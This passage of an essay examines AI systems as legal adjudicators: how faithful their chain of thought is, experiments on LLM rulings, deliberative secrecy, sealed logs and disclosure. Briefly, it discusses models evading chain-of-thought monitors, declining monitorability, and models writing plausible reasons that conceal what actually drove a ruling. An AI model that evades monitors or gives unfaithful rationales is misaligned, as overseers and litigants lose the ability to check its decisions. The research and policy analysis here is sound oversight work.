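Scott Emmons and colleagues, whose 2025 work Li and colleagues discuss, distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer from one that computes it. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, at least some of those steps must be operative. The contrast between recall and science questions in *Reasoning Theater* supports this, as does OpenAI's inference about where Astra can evade its monitors. None of these studies tested legal rulings, so applying them to law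 takes some inference. (Experiments in which LLMs decide invented cases test it more directly.)

An LLM can answer from memory whether a three-year limit applies to unpaid invoices. Its answer is probably fixed before it writes a word, and the reasoning it then writes may contribute little to that answer. This does little harm, because anyone can check the answer against the statute.

A model's written steps are more likely to have produced its answer when the task involves a calculation or a long chain of rules, because the model has to carry the result of each step into the next. Examples include working out the German tenant's deadline, calculating a benefit award from six months of wages, and assembling a chronology from hundreds of pages. In these tasks, a mistake in a written step is also more likely to be the real cause of a wrong outcome.

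An AI's written reasons are probably least reliable in disputes that depend on judgment, such as where a child should live or whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. These questions are hard because the considerations conflict, whereas a science question is hard because the answer takes work to find. A model can therefore settle them on its first inclination, without working anything out. Among these tests, the closest match is the moral dilemmas, where explanations helped least and GPT-5.2 let the pedestrians' sex override its principle. In disputes of this kind, the losing party also can't check the written reasons against anything else.

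Many cases contain all three kinds of question. In an asylum case, an AI may need to reason to establish that two dates in a statement conflict, but it can declare that the conflict destroys the applicant's credibility without any reasoning. A reader who has verified the dates shouldn't assume that the credibility finding is equally trustworthy.

How much a system needs its written reasoning also changes as models improve. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe of the model's activations at the start of the reasoning predicted the final answer better in larger versions of DeepSeek, while in the smallest version its accuracy began near chance. An agency could test its own system by having it decide several hundred past cases with known answers, once with written reasoning and once without. If the system gets 95% of the deadlines right with the reasoning and 50% without, it relies on the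 reasoning for many of its correct answers. If a new version gets 95% either way, it is better at calculating deadlines, but its written steps are no longer good evidence of how it reached the date.

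## Experiments with language models deciding legal cases

Most tests of faithfulness use quiz questions or other tasks that involve little law. Legal scholars have run experiments closer to real judging. They give LLMs invented disputes, some of which human judges had already decided, and vary the facts or the law to see what changes the outcome. They can then compare what drives a model's rulings with the reasons it gives.

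### Models that follow the rule

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges and law students. Like Spamann and Klöhn, they varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, so it decided like the students and unlike the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

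The judges' 2016 opinions left out sympathy, so GPT-4o would give a truer account of its decisions than they did by writing a conventional opinion about precedent. Posner suggested why in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Developers train LLMs on what he calls the official story of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out whatever else influenced the judges. A model trained this way may actually decide cases the way judges claim to. But Posner doubts that an AI's stated reasons are the motivations for its decisions, and the experiment doesn't settle whether they are, because a model trained on so many opinions would probably write about precedent regardless of what had decided the case.

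In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Here, that was the state where both parties lived. So if two Kansas residents collide in Nebraska, a Wyoming judge should apply Nebraska law and a South Dakota judge should apply Kansas law.

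According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident might write opinions that read well, but it would also score 50% if half the cases came from each state and the parties always lived elsewhere.

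The comparison is a little unfair to the judges. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Posner and Saran say that they count any departure from the law as an error, but that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Both original experiments were also published before developers trained these models, so the models may have learned from them.

Not all newer models err by applying the rules too rigidly. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark from October, sorts each ruling by whether it is closest to a sound reference judgment, one that applies the rules too rigidly, or one that uses discretion without legal grounds.

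| System | Sound | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

Claude's mistakes lean towards rigidity, while those of the three open-weight models (which anyone can download) lean towards ungrounded discretion. Letting Qwen search legal sources almost eliminated its ungrounded rulings but not its rigid ones. Rigid mistakes are harder to spot from the published reasons, because the rule the model cites is real and may well apply, and the mistake is that the model gave too little weight to another consideration.

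### When requiring reasons changes little

In Liu's study, Chinese judges awarded the motorcyclist's victim full compensation twice as often when they had to write their reasons first. The most important question for these experiments is whether an AI adjudicator would respond in the same way, since a duty to give reasons can discipline a decision-maker only if it affects their decisions. The most direct evidence comes from *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness.

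Katz and Zamir found that people balanced legal rules against justice, but language models did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons and showing precedents each affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions.

Requiring reasons may have made no difference because the models were already following the rule. If a model applies the rule in 97 runs out of 100 without giving reasons, requiring them can add at most three. Most of Liu's judges departed from the rule when they decided before writing reasons, so writing first could change many more decisions. If this explanation is right, a model's reasons could be entirely faithful even though requiring them doesn't change its decisions. Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law left justice out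 of both their reasoning and their decisions, so the two were at least consistent.

The alternative is that the written reasons don't affect the outcome, because the model has settled on it before writing them, as DeepSeek-R1 often had on recall questions. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) takes a similar view. It argues that people accept judicial opinions because judges work forward from the legal sources to a conclusion, and calls interpretation by LLMs "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". That goes too far for GPT-4o on the war-crimes appeal, where changing the precedent changed the rulings. Something in the legal materials affected the result, whether or not the written reasons did.

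(Posner and Saran's finding that precedent mattered seems to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that it hardly did. Probably the precedent was the main law on the point in the war-crimes case, whereas Katz and Zamir's models already had a rule to obey.)

Which explanation is right matters in practice. If the models already follow the rule, a state that excuses an AI adjudicator from giving reasons will get much the same outcomes, and the losing party will miss the reasons mainly when she wants to appeal. If the reasons don't affect the outcome, a state that requires them as a remedy for bias will get the same biased outcomes with better explanations. A fair test would have the model write its reasons before it states the outcome, as Liu did with about half of his judges.

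The instruction, however, made a large difference. If a claimant misses a deadline because she was in a coma, an agency that tells its model to follow the law will probably refuse her claim, while one that tells the same model to do justice will probably hear it. The model can give respectable reasons for either decision without mentioning the instruction. Katz and Zamir got results between these extremes by asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide, but the models were still far more rigid than people.

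The rigidity may come from more than obedience to a prompt. In a contract experiment described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right.

### The order of the evidence

To tell whether a model's reasons affect its decisions, researchers need a task in which the model has a bias that the reasons could correct. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) provide such a task in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts and asked for a rating of the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Every case had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. The researchers varied only the order of the blocks and whether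 the model also had to give a rating halfway through.

Neither the order of the evidence nor a request for a rating halfway through should affect the final rating. But in an earlier study with the same cases, Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople rated defendants as guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. The order also had a robust effect on GPT-4o and a similar but weaker one on GPT-5.2. Giving a halfway rating affected the final one too, although the pattern in GPT-4o differed from the human one. If an agency has its AI screen claims early and decide them later, the screening itself could change the outcomes.

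Bessis and colleagues then tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification, but none reliably removed the effects in either model. These models had a bias to correct, and asking for justification didn't consistently correct it, which favours the view that giving reasons has little effect on decisions. The result is not conclusive, because the models were asked for a number and not a judgment. Giving reasons may also be ill-suited to correcting this kind of bias, as it was for party loyalty in Chen and Libgober's experiment, if the bias distorts how the model reads the evidence.

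A written justification of a guilt rating will list the witnesses and the fingerprints, but nobody would expect it to mention that the fingerprints came last. An agency can detect an effect of evidence order much more easily than a defendant can. It can run each file in both orders and send the case to a person if the outcomes differ.

### Better advocates and different vendors

Parties also influence a ruling by arguing well, and up to a point they should. A judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a hearing, but must decide the case rather than always side with the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis (2026) study where LLMs fall between these extremes in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either answer. Five cases each came from the United States,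 England and Wales, and Ireland. LLMs of different ability wrote arguments for each side, and other LLMs decided the cases.

Suppose a tenant wins 80 of 100 runs when the stronger model argues for her, and 50 of 100 when it argues for her landlord. The facts and the law are the same in both sets of runs, so the 30-point difference comes from the advocates. Suttle and Lillis also show that how persuadable a model appears depends on whether it hears one advocate or two. Tests in which a single user presses a model to change its mind are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave as a judge. Earlier research they review found that larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

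If the tenant loses because her brief was weak, the ruling may truthfully state that her arguments failed, but she would not learn that a better brief would have won. A court could reduce this problem by having an LLM write the strongest case for each side before the adjudicator decides. This would cost very little and help people without lawyers most.

The choice of AI system can affect the outcome more than the advocates do. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party, not issuing a ruling, but their disagreement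 contrasts sharply with the car accident case, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on every answer. Systems from different companies seem to agree when the law supplies the answer, but can disagree completely when the answer depends on how much a promise is worth. A litigant would see a reasoned decision either way, and might never know that another company's system would have reached the opposite result.

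### Better reasons for the same outcomes

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and national law from recent European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression, along with a list of the precedents the Court had cited. They asked the model to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

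In one version, the model got only basic instructions. In another, a legal expert set out the four steps the Court follows: asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether it acted lawfully, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was proportionate. In a third, the model worked out the steps from the Court's guide. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law compared each step of the model's reasoning with the Court's and scored it out of five.

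The expert's instructions raised the average score for the written reasons from 3.95 to 4.45, but the predictions got no better. The model was right in 18 of 22 cases with basic instructions and in 17 with either set of detailed ones. A program that always answered "violation" would also have been right in 17. The sample is small, and a wrong prediction may still be a defensible reading of the case. Some of the judgments were also published before the model's training cutoff, so the training data may have included them. Even so, an appeal judge should be wary of treating a thorough opinion from an LLM as a sign that the outcome is right.

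The students scored only the final text. Before writing it, GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, more than the assessment itself contained. OpenAI does not release this reasoning and provides at most a short summary, which was empty in half the cases with basic instructions. Raina and colleagues judged the summaries too unreliable to score.

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the assessments. Their grades were consistent but only weakly matched the students'. LLM and human grades also diverged in the Polish exam study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. The models that sat that exam averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning, and the judges said of the work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A state that used several LLMs to review an AI adjudicator's reasons might take their agreement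 as a sign of quality when it only reflected a shared preference in legal prose.

### Open-ended words

Some judges already ask LLMs what ordinary words mean. In his lecture, Posner mentioned a federal appeals judge who had asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the point did not decide the case. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that LLMs' legal interpretations were unstable and matched human judgments poorly.

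*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) is more favourable. It compared people's and LLMs' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a word that decides many lawsuits. The models tracked people's judgments fairly well. Their answers differed significantly from people's on 19 questions, but the difference was extreme on only four, meaning that a random model answer would be higher than a random human one at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

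People's answers varied far more than the models' did. Katz and Zamir found the same lack of variation in models' answers, and note that consistency is usually a virtue in a decision-maker but has drawbacks. If a model rules that a ten-day delay was unreasonable, the ruling may be close to the average person's view, but the model's reasons probably won't show that many people would have accepted the delay. Running the model again won't show this either.

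Founding texts contain many words of this kind. Coan and Surden (2025) list distinctive features of constitutional interpretation, including the age of the text, its "glittering generalities" and the difficulty of amending it. None of these experiments tested constitutional interpretation. The models, many of them now old, decided short, self-contained cases one at a time, and they looked most law-abiding in cases where there was a rule to follow. An interpreter of a charter that forbids "unreasonable" searches has to supply much of the rule, and its early rulings become part of what it reads later.

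Researchers could test whether the order of cases affects how a model interprets a charter by inventing a charter and a hundred disputes. They would give the disputes to several copies of the model in different orders and let each copy keep its own past rulings. If the copies ended up with different meanings for the same clause, the order would have shaped the charter's meaning, even if each copy had justified every reading as what the text required.

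## Secret deliberation and disclosure of an AI's internal process

Researchers find out what influences a model by rerunning a case with one fact changed. A party who loses a real case usually has only the published ruling, and most legal systems stop her from learning much more about how the judge or official reached it.

### Secrecy for judges and officials

French judges swear an oath to keep their deliberations secret. German judges must never reveal how their court discussed a case or voted on it, even after they retire. This secrecy can protect judges accused of serious wrongdoing. In 2008 a German appeal court, in Naumburg, refused to try three of its own judges for deliberately misapplying the law against a father who wanted contact with his son. The three had ruled as a panel in which two votes were enough, so one of them could have dissented, and nobody could prove how any of them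 had voted.

Common-law courts reach a similar result through judicial privilege, which lets a judge refuse to testify about how she decided. Donald Marshall Jr., a Mi'kmaw man from Nova Scotia, spent 11 years in prison for a murder he did not commit. When the province's appeal court acquitted him in 1983, it largely blamed him for his own conviction. One of its judges had been Nova Scotia's attorney general when Marshall was prosecuted. A public inquiry wanted to question the judges about both matters, but in *MacKeigan v. Hickman* (1989) the Supreme Court of Canada held that the inquiry could not compel them to answer. The privilege is weaker in the United States, where an appeal court in 1986 let investigators question the staff of a federal judge suspected of bribery.

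American officials get much the same protection from the *Morgan* cases, a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence himself. The trial court later let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. In 1941 the Supreme Court said the trial court should never have allowed this questioning, because courts owe an official's deliberations the same respect as a judge's.

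*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed exceptions to the rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He made no formal findings, and the government defended him with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court rejected the affidavits and sent the case back for review on the full record. It added that a court may question the officials if they left no findings that explain the decision, but that if they did, the challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

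The second exception is nearly circular, because a challenger needs evidence of bad faith before she may look for it. LLMs also make the first exception less useful, because an agency that uses them to write findings for every decision will always have findings.

### The census case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the rare case in which challengers proved pretext. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and cities sued, fearing many immigrant households would not respond.

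The Court held that the evidence supported Ross's choice, so his stated reason would have passed hard-look review. But it sent the decision back because that reason "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a different majority on each point. Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) reports that the other four conservative justices joined him on the first point and the four liberal justices on the second.

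The Court could tell because the government's own documents contradicted Ross. In June 2018 he added a memo to the record admitting that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge then ordered the government to complete the record and let the challengers question officials. The government challenged the order in the Supreme Court in a separate case, *Department of Commerce v. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York*, arguing that courts may not probe an official's mental processes this way. The justices blocked the questioning of Ross but let the rest go ahead.

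The additional documents, more than 12,000 pages, showed that Commerce staff had first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, Commerce approached the attorney general, and its staff contributed heavily to the letter that the Justice Department eventually sent. The Court says that Commerce "went to great lengths to elicit the request", in a passage reproduced in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*.

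Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down agency action as pretextual, a point that the Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) endorses. Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* notes that the dissenters also feared the ruling would create a new way to challenge agency action. But the ruling did not forbid the citizenship question. A law professor quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case* thought the department could try again with a new rationale but might lack the time before the forms went to print, and the administration gave up within weeks.

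Ross's plan left evidence in emails and witnesses because he had to persuade another department to write a letter. An official with an LLM can get a respectable reason without asking a colleague. The software may keep a record, like the ChatGPT exchanges in the humanities-grants case, but an agency can argue that such exchanges are part of its deliberations. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), a federal appeal court held that an agency may leave deliberative documents out of its administrative record unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour.

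### A chatbot's sentence and a missing heading

A civil judge in Oristano, Sardinia, ruled against a company and left part of a chatbot's reply in the judgment: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment". The company appealed. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, quoted in Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive*, reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing the evidence and issuing rulings.

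In July 2026 the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza, Anf* reports that the court accepted that the judge had evidently used generative AI to draft the judgment, but held that this did not prove the judge had delegated the interpretation, the assessment or the decision. The company has taken the case to Italy's highest court, according to RMF24.

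La Verità's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* prints the rest of the chatbot's sentence, which gives the Cagliari court some support. The chatbot offered a paragraph "consistent with the approach you want to take", which suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach. But a chatbot might write that to any user. The judge's prompts would show whether the judge had asked the chatbot to defend a conclusion or to reach one. Without them, a losing party can hardly prove that the judge delegated the decision.

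Even if a judge decided the case before using the chatbot, the chatbot may have supplied reasons that were not the judge's own. Matteo Pinna, head of the Cagliari bar, told L'Unione Sarda (*L'AI indossa la toga*) that judges show they have understood a case by giving reasons, and that a judge who delegates this task won't notice if the reasoning fails. Article 15 does not clearly reserve the writing of reasons to the judge, so the Cagliari court could separate drafting from deciding.

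A federal court in Nevada went further on 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the state judge in his divorce case. She had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading required by local rules, according to Yona's *No Can Sue*. Phillips said the heading was there, though not in capitals, and concluded that an AI had missed it and the judge had not checked. This was thin evidence, since a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. An *Order to Show Cause* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada had already counted at least ten federal suits by Phillips over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, none successful.

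The court held that the judge was immune from the suit because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. As Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, this immunity applied even on Phillips's allegation that she had relied "wholly" on AI. The court did not decide whether she had used it. The law professor Eugene Volokh, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, points out that the decision does not permit judges to delegate rulings. A litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint but, like the company in Sardinia, would start with only a suspicion and no access to the prompts.

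### Whether the case for secrecy covers a machine

Judges discuss cases more frankly if nobody outside will learn what they said. A model has no career or friendships to protect, so this argument gives little reason to hide its output. The argument is stronger for protecting the prompts of a judge who uses a model. The National Law Review reports that Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, uses an AI tool to look for weaknesses in holdings by testing them against case law. If the losing party could read every doubt such a tool raised, a judge might stop asking it for any, and her rulings would get worse.

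Secrecy also supports judicial independence, because a minister who can't find out how a judge voted can't punish her for it. When a ministry runs an AI adjudicator, however, secrecy weakens independence. The ministry can already read the logs and rewrite the instructions, and secrecy only prevents everyone else from noticing. A dated public record of each change to the instructions would protect the parties better.

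French and German judges also keep their votes secret so that the court can speak with one voice. A single model decides alone, and copies of a model don't have to keep working together after a split vote. But the same concern arises when a judge and an AI disagree. Suppose the log shows that the AI recommended ruling for the tenant and the judge ruled for the landlord. The tenant will quote the recommendation in her appeal, and after a few such appeals judges may find it safer to follow the AI. Some secrecy about the recommendation would protect the judge's independence from the AI.

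The argument from finality is stronger for AI adjudicators than for human ones. Litigation has to end, and it might never end if every losing party could reopen a case by finding something odd in the deliberations. A long chain of thought nearly always contains hesitations and false starts that a lawyer could quote. Rerunning the case can also produce false evidence of bias. If a losing party uses reruns to test 40 facts that had no influence on the outcome, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding at least one apparent bias.

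A court can deal with this by setting a deadline, requiring the challenger to name the suspect fact in advance, and confirming any result with new runs. Finality is therefore a better reason to limit the reopening of cases than to keep the process secret. *Morgan* shouldn't prevent such tests, since running a copy of a model doesn't require any official to testify about her thinking.

### What the record could contain

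People who call for disclosure of an AI's "full internal process" may mean very different records.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | What the agency told the model to do, such as follow the rule strictly | Whether the model did it |
| Model version and settings | How the model decides when testers rerun the file with a fact changed | Anything about the case, until someone runs the tests |
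| Retrieved sources | Which laws and documents the model received, and which it never saw | Which of them influenced the outcome |
| A judge's prompts, drafts and edits, with times | Whether she stated a conclusion first, what she changed, and how long the draft was open | What she thought but did not type |
| Chain of thought | Which considerations the model wrote down before answering | Factors that influenced it without appearing in the text |
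| Activations | What information the model had encoded at each point | Often, which part of it caused the outcome |

The records that are easiest to keep, such as a list of the files an AI retrieved, may be the most useful. If a benefits tribunal's AI never retrieved a letter from a claimant's doctor, the letter cannot have influenced the ruling, and a statement that the AI weighed it is false. A reviewer can establish this from the list without a theory of how the model reasons.

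A model that computes 8,000 activations (internal numerical values) in each of 60 layers for every token would produce 48 billion of them on a file of 100,000 tokens. An agency need not store them if it keeps the exact text and the same version of the model, because running the model on that text again will produce nearly the same numbers. Only specialists could interpret these numbers, and they still disagree about how to do so.

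Unlike everything else in the table, standing instructions apply to every case, as a rule does. If an agency tells its model to treat irregular income as a ground for refusal, applicants should be able to read that instruction before they apply. American freedom-of-information law makes a similar distinction. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold internal deliberations, but not the statements of law and policy they apply.

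### The costs of opening it

Few parties could read all the reasoning an AI adjudicator produces. In Raina and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning was longer than the assessments it wrote, so publishing it would more than double the reading even for a ruling produced in a single run. Case files also contain medical histories and children's names, which would appear throughout the published reasoning.

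Disclosure would also help litigants tailor their arguments to the model. Lawyers have always studied their judges, but they can't argue a case 500 times before the same judge and file the version that won most often. A party who has the instructions, the model version and the search settings can come close to that with a copy of the model, and a party with more money can afford more test runs. A court could reduce the advantage by publishing its instructions immediately but naming the model version only after retiring it, though lawyers may be able to guess the version from the rulings.

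The court often does not have the reasoning text. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that AI companies withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These are good reasons to keep the text from the public, but not from a court's inspector. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, has already received raw chains of thought from several companies under agreed terms. A court that wants the same access should put it in the contract, because the court will have little bargaining power once its judges depend on the software.

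If a model is trained to write reasoning that pleases its readers, that reasoning may also stop showing how the model reaches its decisions.

### Publication, sealed logs or notice of use

Judge Smith's court has chosen the least demanding kind of disclosure. In August 2026 she added a statement to her standing order, calling AI a "productivity tool" for tasks such as editing and summarizing and promising that she never delegates decisions to it. She already required lawyers to disclose some of their AI use, and thought it unfair to expect less of herself. Italy's national lawyers' association, the Anf, objected to the same double standard after the Cagliari ruling, because Italian courts have penalized lawyers for misusing AI.

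Her order is a sensible start and takes little effort. Parties can learn from it which tools she uses, and they can hold her to its promise. But it describes only her general practice. A litigant can't learn from it whether AI drafted the ruling in their case or what the AI was asked, so an order like hers could not have settled the dispute in Sardinia.

With full publication, a journalist could compare thousands of rulings and find that an AI treats one district more harshly, which no single applicant could discover. But the objections about privacy and tailored arguments are serious, and most applicants would get a lot of text they couldn't use.

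Sealed logs seem the best compromise for anything beyond the standing instructions. The agency would keep the prompts, sources, drafts and reasoning for each ruling, and an independent inspector could open them. Suppose a woman suspects that she was refused a housing allowance because of her postcode. She tells the inspector, who reads the log, reruns her file with a different postcode and tells her the result. The Court of Justice accepted a similar arrangement for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where a court or authority sees what the applicant may not. The agency could also print a short code, computed from the log, on each ruling. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so the inspector would notice it.

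A person challenging an AI adjudicator's decision should not have to make the strong showing of bad faith required by *Overton Park* before an inspector opens the AI's log, since the evidence of bad faith would be in the log. A specific suspicion should be enough. The inspector should also open some logs at random, because most people who receive a plausible false reason will never suspect anything. The weakness of this arrangement is that everyone has to trust the inspector, so neither the agency nor the vendor should appoint one.

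He also needs to know whether a model's chain of thought is worth reading. Davies and Bearman's proposal, which updates a preprint from July 2026, would help with this, although it concerns dangerous behaviour by AI systems in general, not courts. They want leading developers to disclose five things:

1. whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of the model's design;
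2. how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4;
3. how the model scores on several kinds of faithfulness test;
4. what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
5. how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

They chose these from 21 candidates by scoring how informative, measurable and practical each one was. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all five, but at least one had reported on each of the five. The companies measure them differently, so a buyer can't easily compare two models.

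The third item is the weakest because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that most faithfulness measures do little better than chance. Davies and Bearman partly allow for this by asking for several tests, each for a different failure. One test rewords the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning. If the model's performance then drops, the original wording carried information that a reader would miss.

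A court could adapt the fifth item directly. Suppose testers plant a bias in 100 rulings and mix them with sound ones. If inspectors who see only the rulings identify 20 of the biased ones, and inspectors who also read the chain of thought identify 45 with no more false alarms, the chain-of-thought logs are worth keeping. If the second group identifies only 22, the court should spend its money on reruns instead.

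Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline, but they note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model's monitorability had fallen. Courts and agencies can apply more direct pressure as customers by refusing to buy a model that fails a monitorability test or whose vendor won't let the inspector read what the model wrote.

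## Published reasons as commitments that bind later rulings

An inspector can open a sealed log to examine how an AI adjudicator reached a particular decision. A court or agency can also hold the adjudicator to its published reasons in later cases. This remedy requires no access to the model's internal process, and it can work even if the published reasons were a rationalization.

### Why giving a reason creates a commitment

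The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that giving a reason for one decision creates a commitment in later ones. He restates the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) with an everyday example. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast, so his reason covers more days than the one he was deciding about.

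Judges' reasons also apply beyond the case they are deciding. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives because it invaded privacy. That reason covered laws unrelated to contraception, and in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Court relied on it to strike down a ban on abortion.

Schauer then argues that a person who gives a reason is provisionally committed to it. If a woman says she donates to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend may ask her to support another charity that does the same. She can refuse because she has run out of money or because the charities differ, but she owes the friend an explanation. Schauer compares this to a promise, because it is wrong to lead people to rely on a statement and then ignore it. A court that gives a reason therefore partly decides future cases whose facts it can't yet know. The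 broader the reason, the more freedom the court gives up, which is one argument for withholding reasons in an emergency.

A published reason can constrain later decisions even if it didn't cause the original one. Schauer doubts that most judicial opinions accurately report how the judge decided, and thinks people exaggerate the importance of candour. The licensing officer with the grudge, for example, wrote that the street already had four bars. A year later, her cousin applies to open a bar on a street with five. If she has to stand by her published reason, she must refuse him or explain why his case is different. This doesn't help the first applicant, but the rationalization now restrains the officer. She also can't foresee who will apply next, so she has some incentive to choose reasons she would accept in other cases.

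### Ways out of a commitment

One objection is that a decision-maker can avoid being bound by her earlier reasons. She can distinguish the new case, perhaps by pointing out that her cousin's bar will serve meals. She can also narrow the earlier reason, by saying she meant only streets near a school, or abandon it.

Later courts can disregard the parts of an opinion that the result did not need, which lawyers call "dicta". In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of his defective car even though he had bought it from a dealer. The judges gave a reason that covered manufacturers in general, but the result needed only a rule about carmakers, or even just about Buick. Schauer points out that nearly every stated reason goes further than the result requires, so a later court can attack almost any reason as dicta.

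*Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) shows how a court can abandon a reason without admitting it. The Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements among homeowners not to sell to Black buyers. It reasoned that court enforcement turns private discrimination into an act of the state. That reason would also have applied when a shopkeeper called the police to remove Black protesters, but the Court avoided using it in the sit-in cases of the 1960s.

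Schauer replies that a court's words still shift the burden of argument, because a lawyer who can quote them has an advantage. That seems right for human lawyers, who have to find a distinction and defend it before sceptical judges. It is less reassuring when the adjudicator is an LLM, which can write a plausible distinction between any two cases in seconds, so someone else has to check the distinctions it draws.

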